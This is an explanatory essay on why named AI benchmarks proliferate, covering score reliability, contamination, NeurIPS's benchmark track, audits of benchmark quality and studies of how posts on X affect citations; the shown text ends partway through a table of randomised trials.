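# The proliferation of named AI benchmarks and the publicity incentives behind them

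## What a benchmark is and who gains from launching one

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions, write computer code and operate other software. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers quote them to show that a method works, and customers look at them before choosing a product. New benchmarks "get created and solved with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, calls many of them "of low quality" but says a popular one is hard to drop because people want to compare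 new models with old ones. There are so many benchmarks partly because a launch, the first public announcement of a benchmark, can benefit the people behind it.

### How a benchmark works

GPQA-Diamond, a well-known test of science knowledge, is a simple benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions with four options each. To test a model, a program puts each question into a standard prompt, sends it to the model, picks the letter out of the reply and checks it against the answer key. The score is the share of correct letters. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues define a benchmark's content as the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether a reply matches the key, and the method for combining many results into one number. The benchmark's design is separate, and covers which ability the makers mean to measure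 and what evidence they have that the score reflects it.

Many newer tasks require open-ended answers rather than a multiple-choice letter. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software engineering problems, and automatic tests run the model's code. APEX-1 comes from Mercor, a data vendor that sells human-written training or test data to firms that build models. Its 400 tasks imitate the work of bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, experts write criteria for each task, a second AI model grades the answers against each criterion, and the final score is the average of four runs.

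A model that has to repair code or browse the web also needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. OpenAI once ran only 477 of that benchmark's 500 problems because of trouble with its infrastructure. GPQA-Diamond is steadier, and the scores that companies report on it match those of independent runs. On other benchmarks, two scores under the same name can come from rather different tests and still appear side by side on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by their scores.

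### A short history

In 1987 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a speech-recognition benchmark on which the best AI systems could not beat plain statistical methods. Interest and funding then dwindled. Quanta Magazine credits the recovery to another benchmark, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In its 2012 contest, an eight-layer neural network easily beat the other programs at recognising what the pictures showed. That result set off the boom in deep learning, the technique behind today's models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has just written a book on benchmarks, thinks they have driven progress despite their flaws.

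Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), released in 2020, has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, which students gathered from free online sources. In December 2023, The Markup reports, Google's chief executive advertised a score of 90.0% on it, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta soon quoted "around 82" for his company's model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), a study of model releases in 2025, observes that headline results have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where the company picks the benchmarks.

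### Why a score can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives an everyday example of a test that lacks it. LinkedIn tells people who finish its puzzles quickly that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs", but nobody should hire them on that basis. The linguist Emily Bender told The Markup that, in every case she knew of, the makers of language benchmarks had not established that their tests measured understanding.

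Even a valid benchmark stops being useful for comparing leading models when they all score too high for it to separate them, which is called saturation. Truong and colleagues note that GLUE, a collection of language tasks, saturated within a year of its launch. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that works only within a certain range. Below that range, every task is too hard and all models look equally bad, while above it they all look equally good.

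Benchmarks can also suffer from contamination, the presence of their questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old ones. The usual remedy is a held-out set of test questions, which the makers keep private so that nobody can train a model on them. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking this approach with a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes. But outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes, and Truong and colleagues worry about organisations that run a private test while selling services to the companies whose models they rank.

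Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A school judged by its exam results will drill its pupils on past papers, and the results will go up whether or not the pupils understand more. Baack and colleagues describe a mild form of this in AI, where developers may tune a model to the format of a known test, and a severe form, where they may train it on the test itself.

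### A four-point lead on 200 questions

Chance is a problem even for a flawless test. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, of which model A answers 60% correctly and model B 64%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the makers could equally well have used. Another draw would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error, which is the typical size of that wobble, equals

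√( p × (1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For A this gives √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, and for B 3.4 points. The gap between the models carries both errors, and √(3.5² + 3.4²) comes to about 4.9 points, which is more than the gap. Two equally able models would finish four or more points apart roughly 40% of the time.

This overstates the uncertainty if both models answered the same questions, as they usually do. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so an unlucky draw of questions lowers both scores and has little effect on the gap. Miller therefore recommends comparing the two models question by question. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the gap falls from 4.9 points to 3.4. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models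 and similarly found that, as a rule of thumb, the error of the gap is about as large as one model's own error. In the example, the 95% range for the true difference still runs from 3 points in A's favour to 11 in B's.

Averaging many answers to each problem shrinks the uncertainty further. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap between two middling models must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and only 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Miller advises people making a new benchmark to write at least 1,000 questions.

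Actual leaderboards have the same problem. The top five models in one ranking on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* score between 55.7% and 59.8%, and Mercor reports a margin of 8 to 9 points either way for each score. The model in first place has probably had some luck as well as ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that this effect inflates the leading score on SWE-bench Verified by 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, including 7 times by less than 0.9 points.

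### What a launch brings its makers

Academics benefit from citations, which universities consider when hiring and promoting. A successful benchmark keeps earning them because people who report scores on it cite its paper. Wei, who wrote *Successful language model evals*, has made two fairly popular benchmarks, and he cites another's count of 40 citations as a sign of its obscurity. That one uses images of diseased tissue. Some of his advice is close to marketing. He writes that a benchmark should produce a single number, and that its maker should offer to run it on other people's models because those whose models do well will like it and promote it. He also thinks the field rewards making benchmarks less than building models, so an ambitious researcher may prefer to build models.

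A model builder, meaning a company or institute that trains and releases AI models, benefits from a results table with its own model on top. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A builder that launches its own benchmark also benefits by choosing what others compete on. Wei made one of his benchmarks, a test of school mathematics in many languages, at Google, and its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic adopted it.

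Data vendors launch benchmarks to attract customers. When Mercor launched APEX-Agents, a 315-task test of AI on office work, *Introducing the APEX-agents benchmark* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) called it the "most realistic and comprehensive" of its kind. Mercor's sales page, *Off-the-shelf data*, uses the same name for 2,620 tasks that model builders can license for training, and offers a further 12,000 as "SWEBench Ext.", named after a benchmark that other people made. A poor score on the public test is thus a reason to buy the data. Practice tasks do not contaminate the test if its own questions are left out, but selling them strongly encourages model builders to optimize for the score, which, by Goodhart's law, tends to make it a worse measure of ability.

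Start-ups have a reason to launch benchmarks because they need to impress investors. AfterQuery, which publishes benchmarks, announced a $30 million funding round at a $300 million valuation on the same web page as an essay on how to build benchmarks. The company also reports annualized revenue of more than $100 million, so the announcement doesn't show what the benchmarks contributed to the funding. An individual with no product to sell can still gain an audience by inventing a test that readers understand at a glance and rerunning it whenever a company releases a model, which provides a regular supply of results to post.

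Some benchmark makers mainly want to influence what other people work on. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, says openly in *Devising ML Metrics* that whoever wants to steer the field has to define its metrics, and that benchmarks capture researchers' attention. Others want to find out what AI systems can do. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, concedes in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that benchmarks have many flaws, but asks listeners to imagine having none.

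Whatever the motive for launching a benchmark, the launch goes better when models score badly. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 reports that benchmark makers are often advised to get scores as low as possible at launch, and argues that following this advice harms everyone in the long run. Low scores are reasonable to want because they leave room for progress. But wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions also lower scores, and a launch chart doesn't show why scores are low.

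### What validation costs

Validation means checking a benchmark's answers, its scoring and whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Most of the expense is expert time. Software maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task they wrote for FrontierCode, a programming benchmark. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) compares this with 106 minutes of machine time per task for its own automated method. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) gives an outside estimate for GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations. With 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews per task and 109 minutes per review, reviewing takes about 12,000 hours, or $566,296 at normal wages. The 109-minute figure comes from a different stage of the project, and the estimate has a confidence rating of low to medium. It also excludes the time spent writing the tasks, so the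 total cost was probably higher.

A benchmark built without experts costs very little. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes a system that built a safety benchmark in a week for $1.34. *FinInteract* (2026) reports a cost of $0.31 per accepted question about company filings, excluding the cost of human spot checks. The pipeline in *MMBench-Live* (2026) refreshes a test of about 6,000 questions on images in an hour or two for around $30. Doing this by hand would take one to two months and cost thousands of dollars or more. The pipeline's makers checked samples by hand and found 96% of the answers correct. That accuracy is respectable for the price, but it implies about 240 wrong answers in the full set, enough to make comparisons unreliable between models that differ by a point or two.

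Running the tests also costs money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one project's bill for testing nine models on nine benchmarks at about $40,000, and a single run of one leading model on GAIA, a test of AI assistants, at up to $2,829. Repeating each question many times, which Wang's figures support, multiplies these costs.

Delay may hurt a benchmark team more than the expense does. A team that spends six months on checking risks finding its benchmark saturated on launch day, a worry that comes up repeatedly in Epoch AI's discussion. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking there, offers GPQA, the larger set that includes GPQA-Diamond, as a counterexample. Experts reviewed and attempted one another's questions, and by his account the benchmark stayed useful for about two years, through a jump in ability that saturated several mathematics tests.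 Careful checking can therefore be worthwhile, but its benefits come later than the attention a benchmark gets in launch week.

A benchmark with careless mistakes also loses users slowly. Wei used one called Natural Questions for a long time, and stopped only when GPT-4 was so good that a "wrong" answer was more often caused by a mistake in the answer key than by the model. No authority requires anyone to find such mistakes before a launch. Consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and the agency's January 2026 draft guidance is voluntary.

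## The NeurIPS benchmark track and the audits of published benchmarks

Other researchers often review academic benchmarks before publication, because the makers want a conference to accept their paper. In 2021 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, set up a Datasets and Benchmarks Track for work that often did not fit the usual kind of paper, which proposes a new algorithm. Accepted papers appear in the conference's proceedings alongside the rest, so a benchmark can earn its makers a publication at a leading venue as well as any later citations.

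### Nearly 2,000 submissions a year

The track received 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). Growth fell from 84% in 2024 to 10% in 2025, and the track's chairs think it has begun to stabilise. NeurIPS does not appear to have published a figure for 2026.

In 2024 the track accepted about 460 papers, or 25.3% of submissions, close to the main conference's rate of 25.8%. By NeurIPS's count, 84% of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or other evaluation. If the acceptance rate was again about a quarter, the track added roughly 400 such papers that year. Researchers can still post rejected papers online and submit them elsewhere, so the number that reach the public is probably larger.

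None of this proves that the track led people to make more benchmarks. It may have attracted papers that would otherwise have gone to other conferences, and interest in language models grew sharply in the same years. The track clearly did raise the standing of this work, which was one of its aims.

### What the reviewers look at

Benchmark papers are hard to review. A mistake can disqualify a paper about a new algorithm, but the chairs observe that a dataset is seldom "technically incorrect" and that its merit is largely a matter of opinion. Reviewers' scores in the track therefore tend to be higher and closer together than in the main conference, and two papers with the same average can differ a lot in value. The chairs responded by asking the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing to rank the papers assigned to them and to write a justification for any that scored below the track's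 average.

For 2025 the organisers also required authors to host their data in a lasting public repository and describe it in a standard machine-readable format called Croissant. They later surveyed authors and reviewers. Of the 155 reviewers who replied, 77% found the data easy to access, about 10% had trouble, and 11% had judged the data from the paper alone.

That 11% is only about 17 people, and the 155 who replied were about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers. Reviewers who answer a survey are probably more diligent than the rest, so the true share may well be higher. Opening a dataset also doesn't mean checking its answer key. Of the 851 authors who replied, 58% agreed that the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, but 25% said the quality of reviewing needed to improve, and some of them complained of AI-generated feedback and of reviewers who took little part in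 the discussion.

### The new name in 2026

The organisers renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets for the 2026 conference. NeurIPS (2026) explained that researchers often disagree about results because they designed, ran or reported their evaluations differently, and that the choice of method matters more as models become standardised. The track now treats evaluation as a subject of research in its own right. It invites studies of saturation, attempts to reproduce earlier evaluations, and negative results. It still welcomes new benchmarks "when scientifically justified".

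The change also makes the requirements for datasets stricter. In its call for papers, NeurIPS expects authors to state which claims their data can support, under what assumptions and with what limits. Releasing a large dataset without saying what problem it addresses is no longer enough. Audits of datasets were already eligible before 2026, but the new wording makes it clearer that researchers can publish papers on the flaws in other people's benchmarks. This helps offset the rewards for launching new ones.

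NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge how rigorously a benchmark's makers designed the tasks and chose the questions, and whether another team could rerun the benchmark from the paper. It also forbids reviewers to use AI models in reviewing. But the mandatory checks for a new benchmark cover only anonymity, the availability of code and, where there is new data, access and documentation. They do not require error bars or evidence that someone has checked the answers. NeurIPS (2026) scheduled the first papers under the new rules for presentation in December, in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, so it is too early for an audit to show whether these papers are better.

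### An audit of 445 benchmark papers

The largest audit so far covers papers that had already passed peer review. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences, including NeurIPS. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model screened these down to 522, and human experts then read those and excluded papers that did not introduce a new or substantially changed benchmark, leaving 445. A team of 29 experts reviewed them using a fixed list of questions about what each benchmark is said to measure, where its tasks come from, how answers are scored and what evidence supports the claim.

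Only 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Readers of the other papers can work out a rough margin of error if they know the number of questions, but they can make the more precise question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends only if the makers have released each model's answers.

Just over half of the papers, 53.4%, presented some evidence of construct validity, but the standard for this was low. The count includes papers that used real programming problems as tasks, which is decent evidence, but also papers that merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers made comparisons that would help readers interpret a score. About a third compared the results with those of a similar benchmark, and about a third compared them with human performance.

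Some of the problems come from definitions. Although 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness", which researchers use in different senses. Such a benchmark can be useful if its makers state which sense they chose, but its name then suggests that it measures more than it does.

The choice of questions causes problems too. In 12.3% of the papers, the benchmark relied entirely on datasets that happened to be readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it handles large numbers. About 43% of the papers reused material from earlier benchmarks, which can carry old mistakes into new tests. Fewer than 10%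 used complete real-world tasks.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether a paper reports a statistical test is probably easier to judge than whether a definition is contested, so the 16% figure should be among the more reliable ones. The experts also judged only what the papers reported, and some benchmark makers may have run checks they didn't write up. Practice may have improved since 2024, when Miller published his advice on error bars. But all 445 papers had passed review at leading conferences, and there is little reason to expect unreviewed benchmarks to be better.

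### Good housekeeping

*BetterBench* (2024), an older and smaller audit by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, examined benchmarks' code and websites as well as their papers. The team drew up 46 good practices from earlier research and interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers, model builders and benchmark makers. They scored 24 benchmarks, mostly well-known ones, from 0 to 15 points on each practice. At least two authors scored each benchmark separately and then agreed on a result.

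Benchmarks did best on design, with an average of 10.7, and worst on implementation, with 6.1. Implementation includes working code and protection against contamination. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the makers neither tested the same model several times nor reported any statistical uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy way to reproduce the published results. MMLU came last with 5.5 points. GPQA, a science test checked by experts, got 11.0, slightly above the 10 points that the audit treats as reasonably good. Anthropic reported scores on both when it introduced its Claude 3 models in 2024, without mentioning the difference in quality.

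A high score in this audit mainly means that a benchmark is well documented and maintained. The audit weights all practices equally, so listing a contact person counts for as much as reporting how well humans do on the test. Reuel and colleagues say they did not assess construct validity, which would take specialists in each subject. A benchmark with excellent documentation could therefore still measure the wrong thing. And because they chose benchmarks in common use, their 24 cases are weak evidence about the hundreds of little-known ones.

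### Ignorance or incentives

Reuel and colleagues assume that most makers of poor benchmarks don't know what a good one requires, and they offer a checklist as a remedy. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre put more of the blame on incentives. Their *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reviews about 110 critical publications from 2014 to 2024. One of these, by Gehrmann and colleagues, describes a mismatch between the work of careful evaluation and the rewards for publishing new models. Academics want to publish methods, companies want to attract customers and investors, and neither gains much by dwelling on a test's weaknesses. Regulators need a measure that works in practice, which matters in Europe because the EU's AI Act calls for benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

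The review also describes how a benchmark can become a standard without anyone having judged it suitable. A team introduces a benchmark together with a new model. If the model becomes popular, other researchers cite the benchmark to compare their own models with the new one, and are eventually expected to report a score on it. The review concludes that policymakers should not rely on citation counts when deciding which benchmarks to trust. It also cites a finding by McIntosh and colleagues that most influential benchmarks were released as preprints, papers posted online without peer review. Stricter reviewing at NeurIPS can do little about a benchmark that is already a standard before any reviewer sees it.

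This review is better evidence of the kinds of problem that exist than of how common they are. Its sample was gathered by following the chain of citations from one well-known critique and left out most papers that introduced benchmarks, so it was weighted toward criticism. The review is also not an official position of the Commission.

A checklist should help if the problem is ignorance, but if incentives are to blame, makers will follow it only when doing so wins them something, such as more users. So it matters whether researchers prefer well-made benchmarks when choosing which to use.

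### Which safety benchmarks people cite

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the adoption of 31 language model safety benchmarks, released between November 2022 and November 2024, with that of 382 other papers on the same topics. The topics were jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). The comparison papers came from four public reading lists. The study measured adoption mainly by citations per day since publication, excluding self-citations.

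Two doctoral researchers then spent more than 220 hours trying to run the code, giving up on any benchmark that still failed after four hours. Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes. The others needed repairs, did not run at all or came without code. Most problems were mundane, such as a mismatched version of a software library or a file path that existed only on the original author's computer. But two teams that repair the same benchmark differently may run slightly different tests.

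Benchmark makers had published their code or data in 87% of cases, compared with 44% for the other papers, and they updated it more often. They did not collect citations significantly faster, but they did collect more stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers use stars to mark projects they like. This weakens the simplest version of the citation motive, in which a benchmark is a dependable way for an academic to get cited.

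Among the 31 benchmarks, papers with more famous authors tended to have more citations. Chu and colleagues measured fame by the h-index of each paper's most prominent author. An h-index of 30 means that 30 of a researcher's papers have at least 30 citations each. The correlation between this h-index and citations per day was 0.71, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both measures rank the papers in the same order. Benchmarks with working code also had more citations than those without accessible code. The researchers measured the tidiness of the code with programs that look for errors and bad style, and found no significant relation between tidiness and either citations or fame.

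### Why 31 papers cannot show the cause

A correlation of 0.71 among 31 papers is unlikely to be a fluke; by a standard approximation, the 95% range runs from about 0.45 to 0.85. But it does not show that a famous name attracts users to a benchmark. Prominent researchers may also make better benchmarks, pick more important subjects, have more money and students to promote the work, and have larger followings on social media. Chu and colleagues warn that they cannot separate these explanations. Separating them would require releasing comparable benchmarks under famous and unknown names, or at least comparing benchmarks whose questions are equally good.

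Nobody measured how good the questions were. A researcher who wants to test a defence against jailbreaks may sensibly prefer realistic attacks in messy code to unrealistic ones in neat code. The study shows that users do not reward neat code, but they may still reward other kinds of quality.

The finding about working code depends on very few papers. According to the study's percentages, about 21 of the 31 benchmarks had code that ran and about seven had no code. Popularity could also lead to working code rather than result from it, since a popular benchmark has many users who report faults, and its makers have a good reason to fix them.

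The small sample also weakens the negative result. If tidier code did correlate with more citations, at a modest 0.3, a study of at most 27 repositories would detect the relation only about a third of the time, and less often after the correction that Chu and colleagues rightly made for testing many relations at once. Their results fit the view that researchers choose benchmarks by reputation and convenience, but don't come close to establishing it.

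### Many benchmarks, few users

Ott and colleagues (2022), cited in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, studied 3,765 benchmarks and found that only a small minority became widely used.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018 and classes seven as "Popular", meaning that they have become a community standard or attracted many citations. The other three labels describe a benchmark's complexity, so the remaining 188 may still have users. Solanke also classes the code repositories of 137 benchmarks as stale, which suggests that many makers have stopped maintaining them. Makers get far more attention and publication credit from launching a benchmark than from answering users' complaints two years later.

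AdvBench, one of the most cited safety tests, has more than 2,600 citations but has only been released as a preprint, which shows that a benchmark can be widely adopted without peer review.

Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed count for geospatial AI, which analyses satellite images to map crops, floods or forests. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* found 401 different benchmarks in 152 papers from 2019 to 2025. On average, each benchmark appeared in 2.6 evaluations. The three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of all evaluations, and 35% of the papers that could be compared used none of the top ten. The number of benchmarks that appear in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Some of that rise may reflect a growing number of papers, but Corley and colleagues found no sign that the field was settling on a common set.

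Nobody can say which geospatial model is best. Even papers that use the same benchmark sometimes report different scores for the same model. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same test, apparently under the same procedure. The scores typically differed by 0.1 points, but in 47 cases they differed by at least 5 points, and in 18 of those by at least 10. One model, CROMA, scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another on a test of mapping cashew plantations. The papers do not give enough detail to show why. Corley and colleagues call this a failure of coordination and include themselves among those responsible.

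### Signs of a slowdown

The supply of new benchmarks may be levelling off. The NeurIPS track grew by only 10% in 2025. Solanke's catalogue lists 57 new safety benchmarks for 2023, about four times as many as for 2022. The number fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. Solanke thinks the field may be moving from making benchmarks to curating and improving them.

The fall in 2025 is doubtful. Solanke marks the 2026 count as provisional because the year was not over, but treats the 2025 count as final without describing a search procedure or a check that the list is complete. The catalogue came out in 2026 and may have missed benchmarks from late 2025 that had not yet attracted much notice.

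Even the fall in 2024 conflicts with other counts. A drop of 18% from 57 leaves about 47 safety benchmarks for that year. Röttger and colleagues, also cited in the Commission researchers' review, found 15 new safety datasets in the first two months of 2024, a pace of 90 a year. Chu and colleagues found 11 benchmarks on their three topics from 2023 and 19 from the first ten months of 2024. The three counts use different definitions, so none refutes the others, but together they make it hard to accept that a decline began in 2024.

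The NeurIPS figures are more reliable, and they rise more slowly and do not fall. They count only submissions to a single track, so they exclude benchmarks that companies launch on their own websites and papers submitted to other conferences.

### Tests that few people need

A benchmark can be worth making even if few people use or cite it. For example, a hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge letters needs a test made of discharge letters, and the test is useful if it helps the hospital choose the right model. The NeurIPS chairs similarly argue that a dataset that fills a gap in a small field may be just as valuable as one for a popular problem.

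Citations are a particularly bad guide to the value of benchmarks built for a specific practical use. In a paper that the Commission researchers discuss, Bao and colleagues suggest that these benchmarks will get far fewer citations than those of interest to machine-learning researchers. The review also reports a study by Blagec and colleagues, who compared the AI tools that medical practitioners said they needed with the available clinical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks did not match those needs, and there were none for the tasks that practitioners wanted most urgently.

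The supply of benchmarks also varies between fields. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, surveyed research papers from 2020 to 2025 and estimated that 9.9% of those on language technology were devoted to benchmarks. The share was only 4.2% for time series forecasting, which predicts things like electricity demand from past measurements. They argue that forecasting has too few good benchmarks, but a low share of papers does not prove a shortage, and they had an incentive to find one because they were launching their own benchmark. They also found a specific fault in GIFT-Eval, an existing test in which half of the data series are of one noisy, hard-to-predict kind. A model can score well on average by handling that kind well and failing on the others. Xue and colleagues balanced their test across eight kinds of series, which is a good reason to create a new benchmark.

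Small benchmarks still need validation, perhaps more of it, because a test with ten users has few people to notice a wrong answer. They also cannot support broad claims about which model is best. Corley and colleagues sensibly propose that anyone introducing a geospatial model report results on a small shared set of tests suited to its purpose, then add specialised tests for whatever is new about it. Under their proposal, that person should also state, for each competing score, whether they reran the model or copied the number from another paper.

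## Posts on X, catchy names and citations

Researchers who announce a benchmark on X, formerly Twitter, usually hope that the attention will bring citations and users. Chu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with prominent authors had more citations, and one possible reason is that prominent researchers have larger audiences. Two large studies of posts on X suggest that publicity has a large effect on citations in computer science. In medicine and the life sciences, however, researchers who picked papers at random and posted about them have mostly found a small effect or none. These studies of posts cover research papers in general and don't isolate papers that introduce benchmarks.

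### Two accounts that share new AI papers

AI conferences accept thousands of papers a year, and many researchers use X to find the interesting ones. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, looked for accounts that post regularly about new preprints, have a large audience and don't mainly promote their owner's work. Only the accounts of AK (@_akhaliq) and Aran Komatsuzaki qualified. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared 9,171 papers and Komatsuzaki 1,273. Half of the papers appeared on X within a day of their release and 95% within a week, so the posts came before most of the citations.

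The two curators may simply pick good papers, so comparing these papers with all others would be unfair. Weissburg and colleagues therefore matched each shared paper with a similar one that neither account had shared. Both papers in a pair had to come from the same venue and year and be free to read. They also had to fall into the same broad bands for the number of authors, and for the h-index and total citations of both the first author and the most prominent one. A program then chose the pairs with the most similar titles and abstracts from the remaining candidates. It found matches for 6,890 of AK's papers and 955 of Komatsuzaki's.

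The median paper that AK shared had 24 citations, compared with 14 for its controls. The medians for Komatsuzaki were 31 and 12. Weissburg and colleagues summarise this as two to three times as many citations, although the ratio for AK is 1.7.

Matching removes only measured differences. The data on authors' institutions were too patchy to use, so a paper from a famous laboratory could have a control from an obscure one. The nine characteristics also leave out how novel a paper is, whether its code works and how hard its authors promoted it. A curator with good taste would pick papers that were going to do well anyway.

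Weissburg and colleagues used reviewers' scores, which they had for 939 of 7,222 pairs, to check for hidden differences in quality. The shared papers and the controls had similar scores. The researchers then subtracted the difference in scores from the difference in citations, assuming that any hidden advantage in quality would affect both. Before this correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than controls to be in the more-cited half, roughly as if 60% of the shared papers and 40% of the controls were in that half. The correction reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

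The correction works only if hidden quality raises reviewers' scores as much as it raises citations, which is doubtful. Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and original, while other researchers often cite what they can use. A benchmark that is easy to run might get ordinary scores but many citations. The posts probably caused some of the gap, but the study can't show how much.

### Half a million papers in computer science and physics

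In *Effects of Research Paper Promotion via ArXiv and X*, Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2025) collected 18,113 computer science papers and 501,766 physics papers. They estimated how promotion affected citations over a paper's first five years, using all the computer science papers and a tenth of the physics papers, published up to 2017. A paper counted as promoted if anyone had posted about it on X.

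Promotion was associated with 44.4 ± 8 more citations in computer science and 6.9 ± 3.5 more in physics. The computer science papers averaged about 70 citations, compared with 19 for the physics papers. The gain in computer science was therefore about six times as large in absolute terms, but only about twice as large relative to the average paper (58% compared with 29%). The relative gain was just as large for citations that the search engine Semantic Scholar classes as highly influential, so the extra citations were probably not all passing mentions.

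Bagchi and colleagues think that word of mouth matters more in computer science than in physics. The effect of posts on citations grew over the first four years in computer science, as one would expect if each new citation led more researchers to the paper, but it did not grow in physics. Revising a preprint, which has little to do with publicity, was associated with similar relative gains in both fields (26% and 22%). Releasing a preprint early was associated with a larger gain in computer science, but that estimate (21.1 ± 17.4 citations) is too imprecise for a meaningful comparison. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that hype and commercial interest in areas such as AI may explain the difference between the fields, and leave this for others to test.

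The estimates come from two statistical models. One predicts a paper's citations from facts such as its authors, venue, subject and date, and the other predicts whether anyone will post about it. In principle the result is sound if either model is correct, but the method needs promoted and unpromoted papers that are otherwise alike. About 82% of the computer science papers with data on X had at least one post, so the papers without one are an unusual minority. The models also used the total number of followers of everyone who posted a paper, which is zero for any paper without a post. With this information, the second model could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because so few papers are comparable, the true uncertainty is probably much larger than ± 8.

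A paper's popularity could also have led to some of the posts about it. Bagchi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that most posts about a paper appear on the day of publication or the day after. But a paper counted as promoted even if its only post came late.

Authors' own posts seem to matter too. Among the computer science papers that somebody had posted about, those posted by an author had 28.4 ± 11.2 more citations than the rest. In physics the difference was 0.8 ± 3.9, which is consistent with no effect. The same doubts apply, since authors may choose to announce the papers they think are their best. By 2022, 78% of the computer science papers had a post, so having one no longer makes a paper stand out.

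### Trials that picked papers at random

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. Researchers post about papers chosen at random and leave the others alone. With enough papers, differences in quality and fame average out between the groups. The table lists six such trials. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) reports the life sciences trial and reviews the four before it. *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?* (Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues, 2025) reports the neurosurgery trial.

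| Field | Papers | Promotion | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 130 | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter (403 Twitter followers at the start) | 4.11 v. 3.65 for controls after two years, not significant |
| Cardiology | 694 | Twitter, with a day of free access | 12% more, disputed |
| Heart and chest surgery | 112 | 13 accounts with 52,983 followers in total | 3.1 v. 0.7 after one year, disputed |
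| Headache medicine | 48 | Press releases, graphics, blogs and several social networks | 11% to 19% more after two years, depending on the database |
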